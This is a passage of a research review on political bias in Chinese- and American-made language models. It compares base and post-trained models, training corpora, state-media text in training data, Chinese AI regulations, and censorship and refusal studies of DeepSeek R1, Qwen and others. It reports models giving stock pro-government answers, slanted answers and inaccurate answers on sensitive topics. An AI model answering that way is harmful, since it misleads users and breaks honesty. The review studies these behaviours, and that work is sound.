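**The corpora largely overlap.** About half of the web text in Common Crawl is in English, as Haslett and colleagues point out, and a developer who needs trillions of tokens will probably use a lot of that English text. The effect of prompt language also suggests that the corpus matters. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested, including the American ones, leaned more towards China's side of US–China disputes when asked in Mandarin. American companies have little reason to train their models to do this, so the shift more likely comes from Chinese text in the corpus. If so, an American-made and a Chinese-made model may both have learned an English-language character and a somewhat different Chinese-language one.

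**The assistants may have been trained on each other's outputs.** This practice, called distillation, would explain the shared advertising phrases. It would also explain why GPT models tend to resemble other companies' models, though they would also do so if they wrote very typical answers. But distillation can't explain why the assistant whose outputs were copied leaned towards American values.

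**Their post-training is similar.** Developers in both countries train assistants to be harmless, and the care statements are mostly about avoiding harm. This could plausibly explain the third of the moral gap that comes from care. It is a less plausible explanation for the assistants' views on casual sex.

**The questionnaires probably miss some differences, at least on politics.** Their format doesn't seem to be the main problem, since tests of practical decisions have not revealed larger differences so far. The choice of topics is a more serious problem. Haslett and colleagues used only 19 of the survey's 290 items, partly because Chinese answers were missing for some topics, including political regimes. We would most expect Chinese-made assistants to differ on these topics. Guey and colleagues found that on US–China disputes the developer's country mattered about as much as the language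 or the issue. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models from different regions made different moral judgements when describing political figures. Censorship could be responsible for the political differences.

The first three explanations are hard to tell apart because each released assistant shows only their combined effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that the effects add up. The gap of −0.285 for Chinese-made assistants on the values survey could then arise in any of these ways:

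| Invented case | From pretraining | From the developer's own post-training | From copied answers | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping corpora | −0.285 | 0 | 0 | −0.285 |
| Different corpora, similar post-training | −0.05 | −0.235 | 0 | −0.285 |
| Different corpora, copied answers | −0.05 | 0 | −0.235 | −0.285 |

In the first case, the persona-transfer account is right about why the assistants are alike. In the other two, the models learned different characters from their corpora, and later training hid the difference. Testing a hundred assistants instead of twenty would not help, because each test would still measure only the combined effect of pretraining and post-training. To separate the two effects, researchers need to measure the base model as well, or replace the developer's post-training with their own.

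## Comparing base models with their post-trained versions

A base model and the assistant made from it have the same architecture, tokenizer and pretraining corpus, so if they answer a question differently, later training must have caused the difference. Bladon and Bent compared seven such pairs and concluded that preferences between countries come from post-training rather than the pretraining text. Two other teams linked political answers to the text that models were trained on, which seems to contradict this.

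Three of the seven pairs come from Western companies: Mistral 7B from France, and Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4 8B from the United States. The other four are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 9B and Zhipu's GLM 4 9B.

### From probabilities to a score

Bladon and Bent prepared 79 short accounts of a dispute between two countries, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft over its territory. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and had Claude translate everything into French and Chinese. Each type of dispute came in two versions, so that the country named first was the aggressor in one and the defender in the other.

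They then asked which country had acted more justifiably, labelled the two countries A and B, and read off the probability that the model's next token would be each letter. They repeated the question with the labels swapped, and also asked which country had acted less justifiably. An invented example with China and the United States shows how the scoring works:

| Question | China's label | P(A) | P(B) | Log-odds for China |
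|---|---|---|---|---|
| More justified | A | 0.90 | 0.09 | ln(0.90 / 0.09) = +2.30 |
| More justified | B | 0.20 | 0.78 | ln(0.78 / 0.20) = +1.36 |
| Less justified | A | 0.10 | 0.88 | ln(0.10 / 0.88) = −2.17 |
| Less justified | B | 0.70 | 0.28 | ln(0.28 / 0.70) = −0.92 |

The average of the first two rows is +1.83, or odds of about 6 to 1 for China. This model has a slight bias towards the letter A, which adds 0.47 to China's score in the first row and subtracts 0.47 in the second, so averaging cancels it. The opposite question gives −1.55, so the sign changes. If the model had named China in answer to both questions, its answers would have depended on the name or the layout rather than on the dispute.

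Bladon and Bent based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which the sign changed for at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. They dropped DeepSeek-LLM 7B, which left no DeepSeek model in the results, because its base model gave much the same answer to both questions. The base model's two sets of scores had a correlation of +0.91, compared with −0.62 for Qwen's assistant.

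### How the seven families shifted

Qwen changed the most. In English, its base model scored −0.15 for China, which is not distinguishable from zero, and its assistant scored +2.91. The odds of siding with China went from roughly even to about 18 to 1. Baichuan moved from −0.25 to +0.17 and GLM from −1.47 to −0.10, while the three Western models moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Yi was the only Chinese model to move away from China, falling from −0.47 to −0.72.

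So six of the seven families shifted towards their maker's side, but only Qwen's assistant ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan's final score is within the margin of error around zero, and GLM's is slightly negative. For the Western models, a shift towards their maker's side only means a shift against China. Mistral's assistant also scored −1.46 for France when asked in English and favoured France only when asked in French (+0.45).

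Seven families are also a small sample, however many scenarios each model answers. If post-training moved models in random directions, six or more of the seven would match their maker's side in 8 of the 128 possible outcomes. Doubling that probability to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.125. The average shift is 1.16 towards the maker's side, and a t-test, which also uses the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032.

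The lower p-value depends on two doubtful cases. GLM's base model may not be a true base model, and Mistral's models rarely gave a valid answer. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.07 without GLM, and about 0.17 without GLM and Mistral. The change in Qwen is therefore much better established than any general rule about developers' nationalities.

Bladon and Bent checked the Qwen result in several ways. To reduce refusals, they had prefaced the assistants' questions with a sentence acknowledging that both sides had valid perspectives. When they gave this sentence to both Qwen models or to neither, the shift stayed above 3. Telling the assistant to answer as neutrally as possible lowered its score from +3.09 to +1.37 but did not remove the preference. With invented countries, the assistant rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, so it doesn't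 need facts about China to show the preference.

But when Qwen's assistant explained its reasoning before choosing, it sided with China only about half the time. It tended to pick whichever country had the label B, even if that meant defending opposite sides of the same dispute. Its log-odds just before the choice still favoured China, but they fell to +0.84, from +2.91 without the reasoning. GLM's assistant went from nearly neutral, at −0.10, to favouring the other country, at −2.47. A forced choice of one letter is therefore a poor guide to how strongly an assistant would favour a country in ordinary use.

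### What kind of post-training could do this

Bladon and Bent cannot tell which stage of post-training changed the preferences, because the developers have not disclosed enough. Experiments with known training data suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the most likely stage. Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example dialogues largely set a model's stances, and that preference training on a popular dataset then changed them little. The preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express nearly the same values. When the team built preference data in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training changed the model's stances too.

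A developer could produce a strong lean without intending to. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 on answers to American opinion surveys. Each example gave the majority answer of one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and they varied one group's share of the examples from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions that the training data covered, the models became more one-sided than the data. The size of this effect depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the base model. A mild slant in Alibaba's example dialogues might therefore be enough to explain a strong preference in Qwen.

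Liu and colleagues also found that models with similar final preferences can differ in how easily a prompt overrides them. Some of their Llama models favoured Republicans' answers after two stages of training. A prompt designed to override this preference flipped 10% of the answers if the first stage had been neutral, but 2% if it had already favoured Republicans. This shows that earlier training can matter even when the default answers look the same. However, both stages were post-training, so the result doesn't show that a pretraining corpus leaves a similar trace.

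### Whether the base models were neutral

Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models, all except GLM's, as near-neutral. But a base model can score close to zero even if the corpus taught it strong preferences.

The model may hardly answer the question. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.0004 in English. With a total that low, a score of −0.7 would come from probabilities of about 0.00013 and 0.00027, leaving out the other 99.96% of the probability. The combined probability was only 0.09 for Mistral's assistant. It was at least 0.99 for each of the other six base models, so this problem doesn't affect Qwen.

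A model can also give a valid letter regardless of what the letter stands for. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The base models' answers depended mainly on how the options were ordered and labelled. Once the researchers averaged over different orders, the base models chose all the options about equally often, regardless of the model's size or corpus. If a base model picks A 80% of the time whatever the question, China scores +1.39 as A and −1.39 as B, which averages to zero. Swapping the labels is still right, but a zero produced this way is not evidence about the corpus.

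The census questions covered topics such as the respondent's sex, income and health insurance, where there is no particular reason for a model to favour one answer. Newer base models may also handle multiple-choice questions better. GLM's base model did show preferences on the country questions. It scored −1.47 for China, and its preferences varied much more between countries than those of any other base model. However, if Zhipu had already trained it on instruction data, as Bladon and Bent suspect, this shows only that their questions work on a partly post-trained model, not whether they work on an ordinary base model.

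The scenario filter does not settle this either. To pass, a scenario needed a change of sign in 30 of the 42 combinations, 21 of which came from assistants. If the sign changed in all 21 assistant combinations, it had to change in only 9 of the 21 base-model combinations, which is fewer than we would expect from random answers. The filter therefore selects scenarios that work on assistants. Lowering the threshold to 50% brought back 75 of the 79 scenarios and did not change the direction of the results, so the filter probably did not create the Qwen result. But checking each base model separately for the fault that ruled out DeepSeek would be more informative.

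### A mixture of speakers can look neutral

The persona-transfer account offers another explanation, because a bare multiple-choice question gives a base model little information about who is answering. Suppose Qwen's base model predicts answers as if 46% of writers side with China 95% of the time and the other 54% do so only 5% of the time. It would then choose China 46.4% of the time, which gives a score of −0.14. If post-training selected the first kind of writer, the score would rise to ln(0.95 / 0.05), or +2.94. The percentages are invented, but the resulting scores nearly match the measured −0.15 and +2.91.

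In that case, the preference would have come from the corpus, and post-training would have selected it. We would see the same two scores if the base model had no preference and post-training created one. Bladon and Bent argue that their test can detect a preference in the Qwen family because it detected one in the assistant. That is true, but the model may answer consistently as one speaker because of post-training. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training created the preference or made an existing one detectable.

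*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* provides evidence that a model's preferences can depend on which character it is playing. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 below harmless ones on Gemma 3 27B's preference direction when the model was the default assistant, and 1.15 above them when it played an evil character. If a base model's answers were averaged over two such characters, much of the difference between harmful and harmless tasks would cancel out.

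Researchers could test for a mixture of writers by asking a base model about two disputes in the same document. In the invented case, if the first answer sides with China, the writer is 94% likely to be of the first kind, and the chance that the second answer also sides with China rises from 46% to 90%. If the model's answers don't depend on who is writing, that chance should stay near 46%. Base models tend to repeat whatever came before, so the first answer should ideally reveal the writer's outlook without mentioning China, for example by defending one-party rule. If even a detailed description of a pro-China writer hardly changed the base model's answers, that would be good evidence that post-training had created the preference.

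### What happened in Chinese

Bladon and Bent's results are weak evidence that the corpus matters. The table shows how each model's score for China changed when the questions were in Chinese instead of English.

| Family | Change in the base model | Change in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 8B | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.13 | −0.99 |
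| Baichuan 2 7B | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| GLM 4 9B | +0.81 | +0.25 |

Bladon and Bent tested whether Chinese prompts had a larger effect on the assistants than on the base models, and found no clear difference (p = 0.66). But all seven base models moved towards China. If the direction were random, the probability of all seven moving the same way would be 2 in 128, or about 0.016. Without Mistral and GLM, whose base models are the least reliable, the probability for the remaining five is about 0.06.

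This fits the suggestion that the similar shift in released assistants comes from Chinese text in the corpus. But the effect is small, and the translations could be partly responsible. Claude wrote them in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so the wording may have suggested an official writer. Testing translations in the style of an ordinary web forum would show how much of the shift comes from the language and how much from the apparent writer.

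### Political opinions in open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training text directly. They chose OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose corpora are open and largely separate. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each training dataset and used language models to classify their political leaning. Most documents had none. In OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, 3.84% of the documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. Every other dataset also contained more left-leaning than right-leaning text.

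For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they computed the stance of each dataset as

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The team measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European websites that help people choose a party to vote for. They presented each statement in 72 versions, including negated and reversed ones, and sampled 30 answers to each version. They then correlated the eight stances in each dataset with the eight stances of the model trained on it.

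| Model | Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Main pretraining corpus | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3 base | Midtraining corpus | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 |
| OLMo 3 finished assistant | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Falcon2 | Pretraining corpus | 0.88 |
| Pythia | Pretraining corpus | 0.66 |

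The average correlation is 0.88, but five of the seven rows come from OLMo 3. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. Even the higher correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight issues; the 95% interval for the first row runs from 0.62 to 0.99.

The bigger difficulty is that the corpora take such similar stances, which correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. A model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own, so the high correlations between models and their own corpora don't show that each model learned its opinions from its own text. Showing that would require corpora that disagree, and Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have established causation. Still, the persona-transfer account depends on corpora being similar in this way. The one clear mismatch was on migration,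 where Pythia slightly supported restrictions and the other models opposed them, even though all the datasets lean the same way.

These results are also compatible with near-neutral base models, because a correlation doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If a corpus has stances of +0.8, +0.4 and −0.6 on three issues and a base model has +0.08, +0.04 and −0.06, the correlation is 1, even though the model is close to neutral on all three. Ceron and colleagues found weaker stances in their base models, and OLMo 3's base model had no significant stance on two of the eight issues. Its later versions leaned in the same directions with different strengths. So OLMo 3's post-training seems to have mostly strengthened opinions that were already there. But the post-training data leaned the same way as the corpus, so it could have produced the same opinions in a base model that lacked them.

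### Chinese state media in the training text

The best evidence that the corpus can change a model's political answers comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which reports six studies tracing state-controlled text from the web into commercial assistants.

The first study searched CulturaX, an open multilingual web corpus, for text that overlapped with news articles scripted by the Chinese state or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. It found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Text in an official voice may therefore matter more than its share of the whole corpus suggests, and the same may be true of chatbot transcripts.

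The second study looked for signs that commercial models, whose corpora are secret, were trained on the same text. The team gave the models the first half of each of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state-media phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases. They were therefore very probably trained on such text, though this doesn't show that it changed their answers.

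The third study tested the effect of the text experimentally. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled media, or general text from CulturaX. A judge model then compared the answers with those of a version that had instruction fine-tuning but no extra pretraining. After only 6,400 documents of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to Chinese-language questions about China in nearly 80% of comparisons. The researchers give an example in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. When they asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model agreed that it was, while the retrained model called China a democracy.

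All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, according to the project's web page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. Some of the 80% may therefore come from training on more Chinese text of any kind. But scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then general Chinese text, so the source of the text mattered as well as its language. The effect also appeared in other languages, and was strongest in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese.

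Because the researchers controlled the text, this experiment is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between corpora and opinions. But it probably overstates the effect the same documents would have in an ordinary corpus. Good Authority notes that recently added documents influence a model more, and in normal pretraining, state media would be mixed with billions of other documents, with most of it coming long before the end. A closer test would be to train two small models from scratch, one with the state-media documents and one without.

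### The same question in two languages

In the fourth and fifth studies, Waight and colleagues asked commercial assistants about politics in both Chinese and English. Nine human annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each prompt was in. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, their ratings did not differ meaningfully from chance. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus (Fortune, 2026). The pattern also held for questions real users had asked.

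The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. In countries with less press freedom, the assistants described the government more favourably in the local language than in English, but there was little difference where the press was freest.

The finding about the 37 countries is a correlation, and press freedom is correlated with other factors too. Languages such as Turkmen have little text on the web, and developers probably do less post-training in them. Weak post-training alone would not explain why the answers favour the government, so it is more plausible that the local text favours the government and there is too little post-training in the language to mask its effect.

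It is less clear whether models learn a whole character from this text or just the official position on particular subjects. The human ratings of GPT-3.5 support the second possibility, since prompting in Chinese made no clear difference to answers that were not about China. The team's automated comparisons did find more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but Chinese state media may well cover those governments favourably too. If the text had taught the model to play an official spokesman, we would also expect changes in how it gives personal advice or responds to a complaint.

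### Newer assistants

The original tests used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Waight and colleagues have since repeated most of these tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Model Audit*, which covers 828 prompts about six countries, found that every assistant was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* shows that the relation with press freedom also holds in newer models.

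*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state-media phrases. Some of that increase may come from a change in method. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the researchers counted a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers had more chances to match.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. *Cross-Model Audit* also compared different assistants in the same language and combined the results into one scale. On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times the average model's. The gap between an assistant's answers in two languages therefore can't show how favourable it is overall.

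The repeat tests left out prompts that an assistant refused in either language, whereas the original study judged refusals like any other answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the 828 prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. If the refused prompts were the most sensitive ones, the newer figures may leave out some of the largest differences.

### How far the findings agree

The three teams measured different things, and most of their findings can be true together.

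| | Bladon and Bent | Ceron and colleagues | Waight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Which country was right in a dispute | Eight policy issues | Political leaders and institutions, mainly China's |
| Language | English, French and Chinese | English | Chinese and English, and the languages of 37 countries |
| Measure | Strength of a forced choice | Match between the pattern of opinions in the data and in the model | How often one answer is more favourable than another |
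| Training stage | Before and after post-training | Several stages of OLMo 3, and two other base models | Extra pretraining, and finished assistants |

The topic matters because a corpus contains many statements about Xi Jinping or the Chinese constitution, but none about an invented airspace incident, so a model has to extend a general attitude to a new case to take sides in the incident. Post-training may be what makes it do so consistently. Bladon and Bent also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, the topics where we would most expect Chinese state media to have an effect.

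The differences in language and measure explain much of the rest. In English, a base model's response to a bare question could reflect a mixture of mostly non-Chinese writers. In Chinese, writing in the official voice is more common, and even American assistants become more favourable to China. Such a shift can show up in most side-by-side comparisons while barely changing the average result of a forced choice. If an answer's favourability varies with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.5 makes the shifted answer more favourable in about 64% of comparisons, and a shift of 1.2 in about 80%.

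The findings do not settle why some Chinese-made assistants favour China even in English. The text that Waight and colleagues studied is a less convincing explanation here, because American assistants were apparently trained on it too and do not behave like DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek may have used much more of it, or post-training may have carried the official position over into English. Qwen's shift from −0.15 to +2.91 suggests that post-training is responsible, but does not show whether it taught the model a new preference or selected a speaker who already had it.

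Researchers could give the 828 political prompts to the base and post-trained versions of Qwen in both languages, having the base model continue a text instead of choosing a letter. If the base model's English continuations were already as favourable to China as the assistant's answers, the corpus would be the simpler explanation. If they became that favourable only after an introduction that suggested an official writer, post-training probably selected a voice the base model could already produce. If no introduction had that effect, post-training probably created the preference.

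## Separating censorship and legal policy from the corpus

Qwen's strong preference for China appeared only after post-training. Alibaba may have changed the assistant's character, or it may have taught the same character how to handle politically sensitive topics. Chinese law gives Alibaba good reason to do the latter. Political restrictions can also enter earlier, through the corpus, or later, through the deployed service. Researchers have to separate these influences before they attribute a difference between Chinese-made and American-made assistants to the pretraining text.

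### Where restrictions can enter

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, while a downloaded model runs on the user's. The table lists the layers in the order they act.

| Layer | What it leaves visible | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rules on training data | Gaps in knowledge and slanted answers, already present in the base model | Two base models that differ only in whether the developer filtered the corpus |
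| Post-training | Refusals and stock answers in the downloaded assistant but not in its base model | Base model against post-trained model |
| Instructions at use | Restrictions that disappear when the same model runs without the developer's system prompt | The same model with and without those instructions |
| Filters on the hosted service | Error messages, blank replies, or one fixed text in place of many different answers | Hosted model against downloaded model, with the same instructions |

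Two other comparisons are useful at every layer. Asking matched neutral questions, such as one about a protest in another country, shows whether a model is cautious about one topic or about everything. If a model answers the same question differently in different languages, the corpus may be the cause, but post-training also varies by language.

Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge and skills. Post-training is therefore not a filter on top of a neutral model, and researchers can't learn what a base model was like by ignoring an assistant's refusals.

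The effects of the layers also don't add up. Suppose a downloaded assistant refuses 40% of sensitive questions, and the service's filter independently blocks half of all of them. The hosted assistant then leaves 70% unanswered. That is only 30 percentage points more than the downloaded version, even though the filter blocks 50% of the questions, because the assistant would have refused some of those anyway.

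The form of a refusal sometimes hints at where it comes from. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sorted refusals into error messages, canned texts that recur word for word, and refusals that the model writes itself. They assume that the first two come from outside filters and the third from fine-tuning. This is reasonable for error messages but less so for canned texts, because a model can learn a fixed sentence in post-training. DeepSeek's R1 gives canned refusals even when people run it on their own computers, where the company's filters don't apply.

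### What the Chinese rules require

The main regulation is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures in 2023 with the agreement of six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August that year. Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public in China, and exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there.

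Article 4 of the Measures requires services to uphold core socialist values. It forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity. It also requires developers to prevent discrimination when they select training data. Pan and Xu (2026) list further duties in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Companies must make sure their training data is lawful, and must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this filing.

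Technical standards give the details. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an early version, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), in February 2024. The current version is a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It has separate chapters on training data, models and safety measures, but a single annex covers the main risks of both training data and generated content. This suggests that developers should exclude from the corpus much the same material that a model must not produce.

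Two companion standards took effect on the same day. SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers how developers collect, process and use pretraining and fine-tuning data. SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) covers the people who label data, including the rules they follow and the training they receive. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the drafts of both. In its notes to the translations, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specification*, CSET explains that the drafts' idea of safety includes censoring text that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

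It is hard to know how closely developers follow these standards. In their introduction to the final text of the main standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But there has been some enforcement. According to the administration's account, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages during a campaign from April to July 2025. Two other companies improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content. The campaign therefore changed one company's corpus and other companies' filters.

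### Policy inside the corpus

Policy and corpus are not cleanly separate explanations, because the rules affect what the corpus contains. If a developer drops a website because of its politics, the model also loses that site's writing about football or cooking. The government also influences what people write. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left Chinese text with little about protests, so a corpus would have that gap even if the developer filtered nothing.

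American developers use this text too. Noels and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. This comparison is better than one between Chinese and English because the language is nearly the same in both scripts and the Western developers were not trying to satisfy Chinese regulators. The most likely cause is a difference between the texts written in each script. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* supports this explanation. It describes a classifier that separates sanitised Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and reports evidence of censorship bias in every model evaluated.

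Models can also pick up restrictions by learning about the law. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The board asked ten models, most of them American, for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch, although the testers were in Australia.

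Google's model plausibly learned about the Cambodian law from its corpus and learned to be cautious about illegal requests in post-training. It seems unlikely that Google set out to enforce Cambodian law in Australia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so knowledge of these laws doesn't have to lead to refusals.

It makes sense to classify restrictions by the stage at which they enter, whatever the reason for them, when testing the persona-transfer account. If a base model gives slanted answers because its developer filtered the corpus for legal reasons, the slant is an effect of the corpus. If the slant appears only in the assistant, its immediate cause is post-training, though the law may still be the reason for it.

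### DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for restrictions specific to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They gathered questions on topics sensitive in China from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and dropped any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 did not properly answer. For all of these, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes before an answer. It gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of the questions and refused the other 2.7% outright.

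They gave the same questions to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and found only 13 clear refusals, mostly about Tiananmen Square. The version of QwQ on Alibaba's own website was much stricter. DeepSeek built strong restrictions into the model, while Alibaba seems to have applied most of its restrictions in the hosted service. Since the Measures regulate services offered to the public in China, a developer could plausibly try to comply with either approach.

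The difference between QwQ and R1 is smaller than 13 against 10,030. R1's rate is 100% because Naseh and colleagues chose questions that it failed to answer. They also counted R1's stock answers, but reported only clear refusals for QwQ. R1 clearly refused about 271 of the questions, so the ratio of clear refusals is about 21 to 1. A separate test suggests that the choice of questions doesn't fully explain R1's strictness. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, and in 66 of the categories R1 failed to answer any of them properly.

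Both companies are Chinese and subject to the same rules, and the questions were in English, so neither nationality nor language can explain why R1 and QwQ differ. A difference between their corpora might explain it, and neither company has disclosed enough to rule that out. But comparisons between models with the same corpus also point to post-training. DeepSeek built R1 and its general-purpose assistant, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model, yet V3 gave a stock answer or a refusal to only 13.4% of the questions. Choosing questions that R1 failed exaggerates the gap between R1 and V3, but probably doesn't explain all of it.

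DeepSeek also trained six smaller models, four based on Qwen and two on Llama, on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The Qwen-based models restricted between 0.26% and 0.30% of answers, and the Llama-based ones 0.15% and 0.25%, so starting from a Chinese company's model made almost no difference. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found more evidence of censorship in the larger Llama-based model, which refused China-related topics in a way that the original Llama did not. The two teams disagree about how strong the restriction is, perhaps because they used different kinds of requests. The difference from the original Llama must come from later training, because the two models share the same pretraining corpus.

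### Refusals by developer and by language

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

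Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered much less than whether the developer was Chinese. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese-made and American-made models on 30 less sensitive topics, which people in China can discuss or for which the government publicises an official account. Limited ability or general caution would have produced similar gaps on both sets of topics.

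A shared Chinese corpus or a common national culture can't easily explain why refusal rates among the Chinese-made models range from 10% to 60%. The law may explain part of the range, because the version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested appeared before the Measures took effect. ChatGLM's academic origins could be another reason it refused less. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and doesn't show that regulation caused the refusals. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* also found a divide between Chinese models aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic users.

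R1's restrictions also extend well beyond Chinese. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions, R1 restricted 99.6% of its answers in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. We would not expect such high rates in English or Farsi if Chinese text in the corpus were the main cause. More likely, DeepSeek trained R1 to restrict its answers in some languages, and this carried over, less reliably, to others.

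Noels and colleagues found a similar separation between topic and language. They analysed 14 models' descriptions of 2,371 political figures, written in up to six languages. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the figure was Chinese, but both had their highest refusal rates in Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of these refusals may not be censorship, because a response of "I don't know this person" may be accurate.

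These results suggest that whether an assistant refuses depends more on choices its developer made after pretraining than on the language of the question or, probably, the language of the corpus.

### Slanted and incomplete answers

A serious objection to this argument is that refusals are a small part of censorship. If Naseh and colleagues had counted only refusals, they would have missed 97.3% of R1's restricted answers. QwQ may have given slanted answers to many of the other 10,017 questions, which a count of refusals would not include.

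Other studies show how much the measure matters. In Pan and Xu's study, DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Baichuan's model refused far more often than DeepSeek's, but only 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate. One Chinese-made model described Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. This could be a trained evasion, or it could be an error caused by a corpus that contained almost nothing about him.

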